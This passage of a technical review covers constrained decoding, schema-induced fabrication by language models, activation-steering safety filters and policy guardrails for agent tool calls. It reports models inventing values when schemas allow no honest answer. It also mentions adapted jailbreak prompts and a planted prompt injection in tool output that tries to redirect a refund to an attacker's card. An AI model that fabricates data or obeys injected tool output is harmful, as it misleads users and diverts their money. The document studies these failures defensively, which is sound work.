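Masking can skew the output even when the model has no preference. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model writes five binary digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The grammar accepts 00000 and all 16 strings that begin with 1. Conditioning gives each of these 17 strings the same probability, but masking produces 00000 half of the time, because half of all attempts begin with 0 and the mask then forces the remaining digits to be 0.

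### Whether conditioning preserves the meaning

*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how masking can reverse a meaning. A model is about to describe something as a great or huge success, but the grammar contains neither adjective. Of the permitted words, "real" is slightly more probable than "major", so greedy decoding picks it. The text then becomes "real disaster", which the grammar allows but is wrong, even though "major success" was also available. Conditioning would make "real" much less probable if the model seldom continues it in a way the grammar accepts.

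But conditioning can also go wrong. Suppose A is "yes", B is "no", and the format allows only a bare answer. The model usually explains a "yes" but leaves a "no" unexplained. Masking cuts off the explanation and gives "yes" 90 per cent of the time, which is what the user needs. Conditioning makes the smallest change to the distribution, but it gives "no" 91 per cent of the time because most of the model's bare answers are "no".

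The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the probabilities of texts but not their meanings, just as the straight-line distance compared velocities without accounting for where the robot was going. Conditioning is a good target when the permitted and forbidden texts differ in substance, as in code that must compile, but a worse one when they differ only in presentation.

### Schemas with no place for "unknown"

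Neither masking nor conditioning helps if the schema excludes the model's most probable answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model filling in a sentiment field gives "unknown" a probability of 98 per cent, "mixed" 1.2 per cent, "positive" 0.5 and "negative" 0.3. If only the last three are valid, both methods rescale them to 60, 25 and 15 per cent. A program that reads the output receives "mixed" with no sign that the model gave it a probability of only 1.2 per cent. The software that applied the mask could have logged a warning, because it had access to the original probabilities, which totalled only 2 per cent for the allowed tokens.

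*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested how models fill such fields. Each input was a social media post with counts of likes and replies but no text from the replies, so any statement about people's reactions had to be invented. Thirteen models answered in prose, in a JSON schema that offered "insufficient evidence", and in a schema that required a concrete value. The prompt contained the schema, but no mask enforced it. The table gives the percentage of answers with invented reactions, in at least 40 trials each.

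| Model | Prose | Schema with "insufficient evidence" | Schema without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100 | 60–100 | 100 |

GPT-5.5 provides the clearest evidence that a format can change an answer's content, because it was almost always honest until the schema allowed no honest answer. The two low figures in the last column come from models that broke the format. Haiku wrote prose instead of JSON in all 40 trials, and Opus refused in 39 of 53. A mask would have prevented these refusals.

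A second test used customer support tickets for calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 invented a value for the required sentiment field in all 20 trials, but it never invented a customer quote, because the quote field accepted any text and the model could write that no quote was available.

Usman also tried masks on five of the open-weight models. With the masks, the models invented reactions in 98 to 100 per cent of trials. Adding "insufficient evidence" to the grammar didn't help, because none of them ever used it for the sentiment field. These models had also invented reactions in at least 82 per cent of their prose answers, so the mask explains little of their behaviour.

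When a schema allows no truthful answer, the constraint itself causes the loss, and designers have to change the schema because no better way of choosing among valid answers can repair it. Adding an "unknown" value fixed the problem for GPT-5.5, but models can also choose that value when their reasoning contains enough information to answer. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) examined cases in which models chose "Unknown" and found that a probe could recover the right answer from 40.6 per cent of their reasoning traces.

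### Lists that must have a minimum length

A schema can also require more facts than a document contains. In *Padding to k*, Barali and Paudel (2026) give the example of an email with a single request and a schema that requires at least three. Qwen3.5-9B returned the request, an unrelated sentence from the email and the sign-off, "Thanks, Alan".

A preregistered study tested eight open-weight models on 558 real documents. When a document had fewer items than the minimum, the models often padded the list, giving more items than the document contained. They did this in 34.5 per cent of cases when the schema set no minimum, 55.4 per cent when the prompt showed a minimum without enforcing it, and 90.1 per cent when a mask enforced it. Permitting "N/A" as an entry under the mask lowered the rate only to 51.0 per cent, even though it gave the models an honest way to produce a valid list.

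Most of the padding is hard to detect because it is real text from the document. About half of the added entries pass a check that each entry occurs in the source. Telling the models that fewer items were acceptable removed the effect on average, but they then missed more true items. Sending the validation error back and asking again made padding much more common, raising the share of padded lists from 10 to 69 per cent for Qwen3.5-9B.

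### Accuracy and reasoning

In many tasks the right answer fits the format, but researchers disagree about whether enforcing the format makes models less likely to find it. The debate began in 2024, when Tam and colleagues reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that JSON and similar formats made models reason less accurately, especially when the format was strict. The company dottxt, which develops software for token masks, replied that the comparison was unfair.

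A format can affect a model's answers through the prompt that asks for it, which may change how the model approaches the problem, and through the mask that enforces it. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated these effects by running the same prompts with and without a mask. They gave six open-weight models competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles, and asked for answers in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. Their scoring accepted right answers in the wrong format, so a lower score meant worse answers. The table gives average scores as percentages.

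| Condition | Right answers | Valid format |
|---|---|---|
| No format requested | 61.5 | – |
| Format requested | 57.3 | 55.7 |
| Format requested and enforced | 55.7 | 92.2 |

Asking for the format lowered scores by about 4 points, and enforcing it with a mask lowered them by another 1.6, so most of the loss came from the request. One likely reason is that the models showed less of their working. About 71 per cent of the formatted answers were shorter than the model's free-form answer to the same question, and right answers turned into wrong ones most often where the length changed most.

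Three recent commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, avoided nearly all of this damage when the prompt asked for a format. On the logic puzzles, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok improved by about 4 to 13 points, apparently because the required fields led them to work through the clues more reliably. This fits *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), which finds that a structured prompt can severely harm a weaker model without harming a strong one. It also cites a causal analysis that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) suggests that a very small model may struggle because it has to fit its intermediate arithmetic between field names, quotation marks and brackets.

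For some models, the mask itself lowers accuracy. GPT-5.4 nano solved 88.9 per cent of the mathematics problems in free text but 29.5 per cent when a mask enforced an XML grammar. Under the mask, it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of doing the calculation. Its predecessor scored 86.7 per cent with the same prompt and mask. Lee and colleagues suspect that the newer model's training had covered enforced JSON but not other formats.

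*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found the opposite pattern from Lee and colleagues' average. Across three models, asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points. Enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b (a noisy estimate) and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. Llama accounts for most of the effect, so the result doesn't overturn the broader study, but an average of 1.6 points is evidently a poor prediction for any particular model. These measurements are also easy to get wrong. An early figure of 27.2 per cent for Qwen was low because the test had cut off the model's thinking.

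Output in a valid format can also contain wrong values. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), all 21 models produced valid JSON more than 84 per cent of the time, but none filled in more than 80.4 per cent of the values correctly. Enforcing the schema changed the accuracy of the values by between −0.7 and +3.3 points in the three models tested.

### Constraints that improve the answer

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that masks get blamed for the effects of different prompts. They prove that masking cannot make the right answer less likely, provided that the prompt and the model's reasoning stay the same and the right answer is valid. Under a mask, the probability of a complete valid answer is

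its original probability / (m₁ × m₂ × … ),

where each m is the total probability of the allowed tokens at one step. None of these factors exceeds 1, so the probability can only rise or stay the same.

The proof is correct but shows less than it may seem to. If the right answer in the earlier example is B with a valid ending, masking raises its probability from 0.09 to 0.1, while the probability of a wrong answer starting with A rises from 0.009 to 0.9. The proof also counts answers in the wrong format as wrong, whereas Lee and colleagues gave credit for such answers. And it assumes the reasoning stays fixed, so it does not cover a mask that forces the model to reason inside a JSON field. The proof is therefore compatible with the losses other researchers measured.

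Nguyen and colleagues found that a well-chosen mask can raise accuracy. In one task, a model reasoned freely about how to join the last letters of four names, and a second model then extracted the answer. Requiring the extracted answer to have exactly four letters raised accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 points across six Qwen models. A mask like this adds information about the answer because it rules out only answers that must be wrong. The largest gain in any of their tests was 17.4 per cent.

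Applying a mask to the reasoning is riskier. Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" usually helped, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score on a 2026 mathematics competition by 6.6 per cent.

Masks are especially useful when software can list every valid option. A model that writes a database query may name a column that doesn't exist, often because it resembles a name from another database. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained LLM Generation over a Refinement Order of Grammar Fragments*, rebuild the grammar while the model writes, so that it contains only names that exist at that point. On their database queries, the share that returned the right result rose from 76 to 100 per cent. The method produced text 10.6 to 17.8 per cent more slowly than an ordinary mask. The model still chose what to ask the database, and the mask corrected only the names it used, so the correction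 could rarely conflict with the model's purpose.

### Letting the model reason before the mask acts

If most of the loss comes from reasoning and formatting at the same time, separating them should help. Lee and colleagues had models answer freely and then convert their answers to the required format in a second pass. Compared with answering directly in the format, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and worsened it in 2. This method requires a second run of the model and about twice as many tokens.

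Letting a model think before it writes the formatted answer improved 43 of the 72 combinations but worsened 11, mostly on the logic puzzles. It didn't help with essays and other open-ended writing, where asking for LaTeX lowered the quality even when the researchers removed the markup before judging.

Another version uses less compute because it needs only one pass. The model reasons in ordinary prose, and the mask switches on when the model starts its final answer. Nguyen and colleagues found that this added fewer than 15 tokens.

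*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* uses ln(1/m) to explain why a free draft helps. With the draft in its context, the model gives more probability to tokens that the format allows, so the mask removes less. If a draft raised m from 0.01 to 0.5 at one step, for example, ln(1/m) would fall from 4.61 to 0.69 nats.

### Sampling from the conditional distribution

Other researchers apply the format from the start and try to replace masking with conditioning. The simplest way is *rejection sampling*, which generates complete answers without a mask until one is valid. It is exact but wasteful. In the example with A and B, it takes about ten attempts on average (1/0.099), and Parys and colleagues note that in many structured tasks fewer than one attempt in a hundred succeeds.

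Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, reach the same distribution by multiplying each token's probability by a correction factor and rescaling. The correct factor is the probability that the unconstrained model would complete a valid text after that token. In the example, the factors are 0.01 for A and 0.9 for B. The products are 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for A and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for B, which rescale to the 9 and 91 per cent of the conditional distribution.

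Nobody can compute these factors exactly for a real model, because that would mean adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations. Park and colleagues therefore estimate them with an algorithm called ASAp. It starts by setting every permitted token's factor to 1, which is ordinary masking, and lowers the factors as it encounters dead ends. Suppose the first answer starts with A and shows that only 1 per cent of the probability after A leads to a valid answer. ASAp then lowers A's factor to 0.01, and the probability that the next answer starts with A becomes 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.1), or about 8 per cent.

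ASAp's answers often have a higher probability under the original model than those from masking. But its first answers are as skewed as masking's, and Parys and colleagues point out that it has no rule for when its estimates are good enough. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that ASAp also becomes slow when there are many ways to go wrong, because it has to encounter each error before it can avoid it. Other methods make a series of random changes to a valid answer, accepting or rejecting each so that the results gradually approach the conditional distribution. Like ASAp, they are exact only in the limit. *AdapTrack* (2025) instead lets the model backtrack from a bad choice.

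Parys and colleagues' own method, CARS, is exact from the first answer. It generates answers without an ordinary mask and discards invalid ones, but it also records every forbidden token it could have produced at each step and excludes those tokens when a later attempt reaches the same point. In the example, an attempt at first has a 9.9 per cent chance of being valid. After one attempt that starts with A, CARS has ruled out all the invalid endings after A, and the chance rises to 0.099/0.109, or 91 per cent.

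Real grammars are harder to satisfy. When CARS was used to write test files for a database program, it still rejected 70 to 95 per cent of attempts after 100 samples, although a simpler method that records only the errors it has made rejected more than 99 per cent after 1,000. CARS suits tasks that need many different answers to one prompt, because information from earlier answers helps it produce later ones, but it is much less useful when someone needs a single answer.

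### A correction learned in advance

In August 2026, Özgü and colleagues published SHIM, a method that does most of its work before the model is in use. For a given grammar, they generate 1,000 texts without a mask, recording the parser's state at each token and whether the finished text was valid. They then train a small statistical model to predict validity from the parser's state, the characters of any unfinished word and the next token. During use, SHIM multiplies each permitted token's probability by this prediction. It changes only the output probabilities, whereas some other methods steer a model's internal states.

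They compared SHIM with masking and ASAp on 14 grammars for short logical formulas, using the model Mistral-7B. The table gives averages over the grammars. The divergence measures how far the conditional distribution is from each method's distribution, so lower is better and zero is a perfect match.

| Method | Divergence in nats | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp, 100 samples | 0.351 | 16.62 |
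| SHIM with logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |
| SHIM with a small neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 |

With only 100 samples, ASAp was farther from its target than plain masking on 11 of the 14 grammars. The simpler version of SHIM was slightly faster than masking, probably because it avoids early choices that force the model into long endings. The difference in speed was much larger on database queries, where SHIM averaged between 4 and 5 seconds per answer and ASAp averaged 80 seconds. With the full grammar, ASAp needed about 84 minutes for one answer.

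SHIM needs a new set of 1,000 samples and up to five more minutes of fitting for each combination of grammar and model, so it is worthwhile only when many requests use the same grammar. Its estimates can also be wrong. On one of the four database queries, which had to combine two tables, plain masking stayed closer to the conditional distribution than SHIM did. Özgü and colleagues did not measure whether SHIM's answers were correct more often, and the "yes" and "no" example shows that a smaller divergence does not guarantee that they are.

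### Training under the mask

Tuccio and colleagues change the model instead of the sampling. Their method, GrammarRL, trains the model with the mask in place, just as the earlier experiments trained agents with a safety filter. For each input, the model generates four valid answers, and training raises the probability of the higher-scoring ones.

The scores need no human labels. A frozen copy of the original model computes how probable each answer is given the input, and how probable the input is given the answer. The second score penalises fluent answers that lose information. Both scores use the model's unmasked probabilities, which show how improbable each token was. Rescaling after a mask removes that information, much as projection removed information about how far an unsafe action was from the limit.

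They tested three Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, on translating English into a written notation for sign language, classifying scientific abstracts and finding names in news text. Compared with greedy decoding under the same mask, training raised scores by an average of 9.8 points on a 100-point scale and improved all nine combinations of model and task. The smallest model gained the most on the sign-language task, where its score rose from 34.2 to 57.0. Answers take no longer to generate after training.

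*Beam search*, an alternative that needs no training, keeps several partial answers at each step and continues the most probable ones. It roughly triples the computation for each answer here, but with the largest model it scored 85.7 at finding names, against 78.7 for GrammarRL. The two ratings also have to be balanced. When Tuccio and colleagues used only one of them, the smallest model classified abstracts worse than before training.

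The training takes computing power, and designers have to repeat it whenever the grammar changes. Retraining is reasonable for a format that stays the same for months, but impractical for one that a user writes on the spot.

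## Language-model text edited or steered away from forbidden content

No grammar separates harmful replies from harmless ones the way the JSON grammar separates valid JSON from invalid, so content filters rely on word lists or trained classifiers, which can forbid the wrong texts. To correct a text instead of blocking it, a filter also needs to measure how far apart two texts are. Counting changed letters is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed, and the distance between a model's internal states may not be much better.

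### Automatic word substitution

In 2008 OneNewsNow, the news site of the conservative American Family Association, passed Associated Press stories through a filter that replaced "gay" with "homosexual". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gay becomes Homosexual* (2008), the staff felt that "gay" put homosexuality in a positive light. The filter worked as they intended on phrases such as "gay marriage". But when the sprinter Tyson Gay ran in the US Olympic trials, the site reported that "Tyson Homosexual easily won his semifinal for the 100 meters". It also renamed the basketball player Rudy Gay. The staff had not meant to change surnames, so they removed "gay" from the filter's word list.

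Language Log's *U.S. sprinter undergoes search-and-replace* (2008) mentions a similar accident in which a Reuters report on bees said that "Queen Elizabeth has 10 times the lifespan of workers".

Yahoo's email software had already caused the same kind of damage with the substitutions described in Techdirt's *Yahoo Changing Emails* (2002). Some English words are also commands in JavaScript, a programming language for web pages, and attackers could hide such commands in an email. To block them, the software changed "mocha" to "espresso" and the letters "eval" to "review". CBS News' *Yahoo! Can Make You Seem Like Yo-Yo* reports that "evaluate" arrived as "reviewuate" and "medieval" as "medireview".

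Each substitute was fairly close in meaning to the string it replaced, but the filter ignored the surrounding letters and sentence. It also checked for English words, when the danger came from code. Microsoft's Hotmail blocked the code and left the words alone, so Yahoo could have protected its users without changing what they wrote.

### An edit that serves the user

In Bajcsy and Fisac's microwave example, described at the start, the filter makes a better correction. It changes "a bowl" to "a microwave-safe bowl", so the child can still heat the meal safely.

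This edit adds 15 characters by inserting "microwave-safe" and a space, whereas changing "a bowl" to "no bowl" takes only two single-character changes. Both edits keep metal out of the microwave, but the smaller one leaves the child without the meal. Finding the useful edit requires knowing what the child wants and what could go wrong.

Bajcsy and Fisac's proposed filter combines a monitor, a fallback policy and an intervention scheme, like the robot filters described at the start. Its monitor allows for the worst thing the person might plausibly do next, so it has to cover the case where a child picks the metal bowl, even if most children would pick a ceramic one.

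They want the filter to modify replies "minimally", but their ideal filter is a least-restrictive one, which intervenes as rarely as possible and, when it does intervene, switches to the fallback. The design permits an edit like the one in the microwave example but includes no method for finding it. As anecdotal evidence that a language model could help, they showed GPT-4 a conversation about making popcorn, and it pointed out that the bowl might not be microwave-safe.

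Both researchers later helped to build a filter of this kind. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model to judge actions by their eventual consequences, such as a crash, instead of by their wording. In one test, a second language model played a driver in a simulation, and the filter wrote advice whenever the driver's intended action looked dangerous. The share of runs that reached the goal safely rose from 44.9 to 64.2 per cent. For a driver that listened only to urgent advice, the filter stressed the danger of the obstacle and put the recommended action in capitals, and the share rose from 26.4 to 41.6 per cent.

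The researchers supplied the correct steering action in the prompt, so this test measured only how well the filter could phrase it. But they judged the advice by whether the driver arrived, which is closer to the user's intent than any measure of distance between sentences. Their method needs a simulator that shows what happens after each reply, and few conversations have one.

### Steering the model's internal states

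Other filters act before there is any text to edit. *Activation steering* changes a language model's *hidden states* while the model generates text. At each token, every layer computes a hidden state, which is a list of numbers that carries information about the text so far. In Qwen2-1.5B, a small open-weight model, this list has 1,536 numbers.

BarrierSteer, which Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Barrier Steering*, bases the change on a control barrier function. They collected replies to harmful requests and had a classifier label each one safe or unsafe. They then trained small neural networks to give a positive number h(z) for hidden states z from safe replies and a negative number for those from unsafe ones. By default, the software merges four such networks into one smooth function.

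If h(z) is negative at some token, the filter treats the change from the previous token's state y to the current state z as a velocity. It finds the velocity u that is

closest to z − y, subject to ∇h(z)·u ≥ −αh(z),

and replaces z with y + u. This is the CBF condition from the robots, with α as the strength of the correction, and the one-line projection formula solves it. The solution takes 2.4 milliseconds per corrected token. An earlier method called SaP, which searches step by step for a nearby safe state, takes 191.

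The filter makes the smallest correction that satisfies the condition, which doesn't necessarily lead to the nearest safe state. Suppose the boundary is flat and h is the distance from it. If the previous state was 1 unit inside the safe set and the current one is 1 unit outside, directly opposite, the nearest safe state is 1 unit away. With α = 0.01, the filter moves the state 2.01 units, because it has to cancel the whole outward movement. If the previous state was also 1 unit outside, the filter moves the current one by only 0.01 and leaves it unsafe. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that a single correction may not bring the state into the safe set.

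BarrierSteer was tested on four open-weight models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The table gives percentages before and after adding the filter. "Standard" prompts come from a fixed benchmark of attempts to elicit harmful replies, and "adapted" prompts were tailored to the defended model.

| Model | Harmful replies, standard | Harmful replies, adapted | Harmless prompts refused | General knowledge | School mathematics |
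|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 → 0.0 | 70 → 53 | 28.0 → 32.0 | 71.9 → 71.9 | 74.2 → 73.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74 → 20 | 20.4 → 21.0 | 64.7 → 63.1 | 64.2 → 62.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72 → 2 | 41.6 → 43.4 | 46.5 → 46.6 | 20.9 → 20.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62 → 25 | 27.6 → 29.4 | 55.7 → 55.7 | 24.9 → 13.0 |

The filter almost eliminated harmful replies to the standard prompts, and three of the models lost little accuracy. But Qwen2's score in mathematics fell by nearly half. The barrier may have misclassified ordinary arithmetic as unsafe text. However, three other steering methods also lowered the score to between 12 and 13 per cent, and making BarrierSteer's correction ten times weaker didn't restore it. These results suggest a shared cause, such as how the software intervenes in this small model. Counting how often the barrier acts on mathematics problems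 would help distinguish these explanations.

Stronger corrections can do far more damage. For Ministral, raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 increased the share of harmless prompts refused from 21 to 68 per cent and cut the mathematics score from 62.6 to 10.3, though results varied widely between runs. For Qwen2, raising α from 0.01 to 1 increased refusals from 29 to 77 per cent. Designers can change α without retraining anything, but a value that is safe for one model may badly damage another.

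### Adding a margin

A CBF keeps a state inside the safe set but allows it to come arbitrarily close to the boundary. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, add a buffer. Let h be the amount by which a text's toxicity score stays below the permitted limit, and let ε be the smallest amount the designers will accept. The filter uses a *barrier Lyapunov function*, such as

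V = ln(h / (h − ε)),

which grows without limit as h falls towards ε. With ε = 0.1, V is 0.41 at h = 0.3, 1.10 at 0.15 and 2.40 at 0.11. Whenever h is below a chosen target, the filter must bring V down towards its value at the target. Among the corrections that do this, it picks the one closest to the proposed control.

A margin can compensate for small errors in the classifier. If the score is never wrong by more than 0.06 and the filter keeps a margin of 0.1, the true margin is at least 0.04. But the margin also enlarges the forbidden region, so a classifier that already flags innocent text, as OneNewsNow's filter did, will flag more of it.

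The only test used a simulated transformer, the type of network behind language models, with two tokens, each a point on a circle, and it produced no text. Over 150 runs, the median closest approach to the limit was 0.34 with the new filter and 0.08 with an ordinary control barrier function (CBF) filter. The typical size of the control rose 56-fold, from 0.43 to 24.2. Even so, 1.3 per cent of runs broke the margin. The theorem rules this out only for a filter that acts continuously instead of in steps.

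Singh and colleagues make no claim about deployed language models. The simulation can't show how the extra control would affect fluency or usefulness, but if small changes are supposed to preserve the meaning, a much stronger push is a reason for concern.

### Whether a small move preserves the meaning

Least-distance steering is meant to keep the text similar by keeping the hidden state close to the original. The network is continuous, so a small enough change to a hidden state hardly alters the probabilities of the next token. But the text can still change completely, because the model picks one token and then continues from it.

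Suppose a model has written "Taken together, these two medicines are" and gives "safe" a probability of 0.48 and "dangerous" 0.47. If the software always picks the most probable token, as it did in the BarrierSteer tests, a correction that shifts 0.01 from "safe" to "dangerous" reverses the advice. A much larger shift might have no effect where one token has a probability of 0.99. The straight-line distance gives all 1,536 numbers equal weight, although some affect the next token far more than others.

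The published tests don't settle how often this matters. The closest thing to a test of fluency is the average rating of conversational answers, which barely changed on Gemma, from 7.19 to 7.15 out of 10. But the questions were harmless, so the filter should rarely have acted, and the ratings are weak evidence about the replies it does correct. The refusal test is more relevant because its harmless prompts resemble dangerous ones, but it counts refusals and doesn't check whether the remaining answers kept their meaning. A direct test would generate each reply with and without steering, keep the pairs in which the filter acted, and ask people whether both replies answer the question in the same way.

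Scores for harmlessness can't replace such a test. A reply that has turned into nonsense is harmless too, and so is a refusal.

### Whether the learned boundary is the intended one

BarrierSteer's guarantee applies to the boundary the networks have learned. Tran and colleagues state that it covers the safety of the text only if that boundary captures the intended property. They also warn that later layers can turn a hidden state that looks safe into an unsafe reply.

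The training data make some mismatch likely. Each token gets the label of its whole reply, so a polite opening sentence counts as unsafe if harmful instructions follow. That label may be justified, because the hidden state also reflects the request, but it doesn't show where the harm begins. The same classifier labelled the training replies and graded the final ones, so if it mislabels some kind of text, the barrier can learn the error and the test won't reveal it.

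The adapted prompts provide the clearest evidence of a mismatch. Gemma gave no harmful replies to the standard prompts but still replied harmfully to 53 per cent of the adapted ones.

In another experiment, Tran and colleagues trained a separate barrier for each of 14 kinds of harm. With only the copyright barrier active, Qwen2's rate of harmful replies across all 14 kinds fell from 22.8 to 5.7 per cent. Merging all 14 barriers lowered it to 0.9 per cent. They take results like the copyright one as a sign that barriers generalise, but a barrier that detected only copyright violations should have had little effect on replies about violence or fraud. The experiment also used α = 1, the setting at which Qwen2 refused 77 per cent of harmless prompts in the other tests, so some of the improvement may come from disrupting replies in general.

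### Rewriting a finished reply

A filter that waits for the complete reply can compare it with the corrected version. Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026), in *RAIL Guard*, made this comparison using their company's own product, which scores replies from 0 to 10 on eight qualities, including safety, privacy and transparency. They collected 4,276 replies from four commercial models and tried three ways of fixing the 426 that scored below 7 overall.

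| Method | Replies that passed | Usefulness, 1 to 5 | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original replies | – | 4.70 | – |
| Same model tries again without feedback | 49.1% | 4.74 | – |
| Same model revises using the scores | 60.3% | 4.78 | 0.872 |
| Separate safety-tuned model rewrites | 96.9% | 3.65 | 0.758 |

The separate model brought nearly every reply up to the product's standards but made the replies much less useful, according to a language model that judged them. The original model preserved more of the content and usefulness but often missed the threshold. In 21 cases its revisions made the reply worse.

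The similarity score compares numerical representations of the two texts, so it reflects meaning better than a count of changed letters, but it can still be high for a sentence and its negation. The study also measures the rewriting of weak replies more than the removal of dangerous content, because fewer than 1 per cent of all replies failed on safety, while over 90 per cent failed on transparency and on accountability. It used the same product to select the failing replies and to determine when a rewrite had succeeded.

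### Silent edits and open refusals

None of the three methods included a notice to the user that the text had changed. Yahoo hadn't told its users either, so a recipient who saw "reviewuate" could reasonably think the sender had misspelled "evaluate". That error was at least visible, but when "mocha" became "espresso", the sentence still made sense and the recipient had no reason to doubt it. A language model's edits are usually fluent, so they are more like the "espresso" change.

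Suppose someone asks how to clean an oven with two products, and a filter removes the second because the mixture gives off toxic gas. If the reply describes only the first product, the user may assume that the model overlooked the second and add it anyway. An open refusal avoids this misunderstanding but doesn't help the user clean the oven. A partial answer can give instructions for the first product and disclose that the second was left out because the two are dangerous together, which serves both the user's purpose and the designers'.

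Some edits don't need a notice. Adding "microwave-safe", for example, gives the child true information and removes nothing the child needs. A notice matters more when the filter has removed or reversed something the user would otherwise rely on. But people learn to ignore frequent notices, and a detailed notice can help someone looking for gaps in the filter.

Refusing can be unsafe. Pandya and colleagues compared their driving filter with one that stopped when it detected danger. The stopping filter had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended before the car could crash, whereas a real car would have kept moving. No more cars reached their goal with it than with no filter. When someone needs advice within seconds, a corrected reply is better than none, and an explanation can come later.

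Filters that edit a finished reply can most easily give users an accurate notice of what changed, because the software has both versions. BarrierSteer steers the reply while the model is writing it, so there is no original to compare. The software could report that it intervened, and at which tokens, but not what the user would otherwise have read. Running the model again without steering would provide a comparison, but it would also generate the text that the filter was meant to prevent.

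## Tool calls repaired to the nearest permitted call

The filters in the previous section changed what a language model wrote. A model working as an agent also acts, through *tool calls*. Each call names an operation and supplies its *arguments*, the details the operation needs. To refund an order, for example, a customer-service agent names the refund operation and gives the order number, the items and the account to refund. A filter that changes such a call can redirect the money. Software carries out the call and returns the result, which the model reads before choosing its next step.

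The number of arguments a filter changes in a tool call is a poor measure of how much it changes the outcome. Calls look easier to repair than sentences because a filter can change one argument and leave the others alone, but the repaired call may do something the user didn't agree to. For example, a refund to a credit card differs from a refund to a gift card in one argument, but a customer who agreed to the gift card has not agreed to the credit card, even if company policy permits only the credit card.

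### Checking a call against a written policy

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LeanGuard*, introduced a guardrail in November that can search for a permitted version of a denied call and prove that the policy permits it. They write the policy in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. Each rule is a permit, a requirement or a prohibition, and a call goes through only if

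- at least one permit covers it,
- it meets every requirement that applies,
- no prohibition applies, and
- no check fails because data are missing or malformed.

Rules can refer to earlier events as well as the current situation. For example, one rule requires the agent to have looked up an order before changing it. LeanGuard checks the rules using facts from the company's database and a log of earlier events, never the agent's own statements. In one example, an attacker plants instructions in a tool's output to charge a price difference to the attacker's gift card. LeanGuard denies the call because the card isn't on the customer's account and the customer hasn't confirmed the charge.

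Sankar and colleagues tested the guardrail on τ²-bench, a set of tasks in which an agent serves a simulated customer of a shop, an airline or a telephone company. A language model drafted the policies from the benchmark's written rules, and people corrected the drafts. Five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, each attempted 278 tasks. Without the guardrail, they executed at least 33 calls that the Lean policy forbids, and with it they executed none.

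### The search for a permitted edit

Suppose LeanGuard has denied a call with arguments x. A repair is a new set of arguments x′, taken from a finite list of candidates, for which

EditOK(x, x′) is true and Policy(x′) = allow.

The second condition applies the check described above to the new arguments, with the rest of the situation unchanged. EditOK is a separate, hand-written condition that defines which edits preserve the user's intent. Most of the projections and shields described earlier have no such condition.

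The search takes up to 32 candidate edits in order of preference and tries to prove that each one qualifies. It returns the first edit for which it finds a complete proof, and Lean's kernel, the small core program that verifies every proof, checks that proof. The "nearest" permitted call is the first one on the list that the search can prove qualifies. This avoids having to measure the distance between a gift card and a credit card, but somebody still has to choose the edits and put them in order.

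Access control offers another definition of "nearest". When an organisation's access rules deny a request, *EXTree* (2026) looks for the set of changes with the lowest total penalty that would get it approved. The penalty for each change reflects how realistically the user can make it. Repeating a request during office hours, for instance, would normally carry a lower penalty than moving to another department. The software gives the user the result as advice and doesn't alter the request.

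### Spending 40 instead of 70

Sankar and colleagues illustrate repair with an account that has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget. The agent proposes to spend another 70, but the policy permits at most 40, so the search can repair the call by changing 70 to 40. They add that this holds "when the task allows a smaller amount".

If an agent tries to donate 70 units from a budget of 40, reducing the donation to 40 usually still serves the user's purpose. The charity receives 40 units now, and the donor can send the other 30 when the budget renews. But if the agent is buying an item that costs 70, a payment of 40 doesn't buy it. The shop may reject the payment, and then little is lost. If the shop instead keeps the 40 units as a non-refundable deposit, the user has used up the budget and still doesn't have the item. Spending nothing would have been better, although 0 is farther from 70 than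 40 is. The user might also prefer a cheaper item or a larger budget.

The two payments can have the same form and face the same budget rule, so EditOK has to distinguish them. For the donation, it could require the same recipient and allow any positive amount up to the original. For the purchase, it could require the amount to equal the price. No candidate for the purchase would then satisfy both EditOK and the budget rule, so the denial would stand.

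Even the condition for donations can be wrong. Suppose a sponsor doubles every gift of 50 units or more. The original donation of 70 units would have brought the charity 140, but the repaired donation of 40 brings it only 40. If the donor would rather wait and send 70 next month, the repair has defeated the purpose of the gift. The software can't account for this unless somebody has recorded the sponsor's offer and the donor's reason for choosing 70.

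### What the search repaired

To test the search, Sankar and colleagues used Lean to replay the logs of every guarded conversation. The logs contained 1,613 denials, which the table groups by what would have fixed them.

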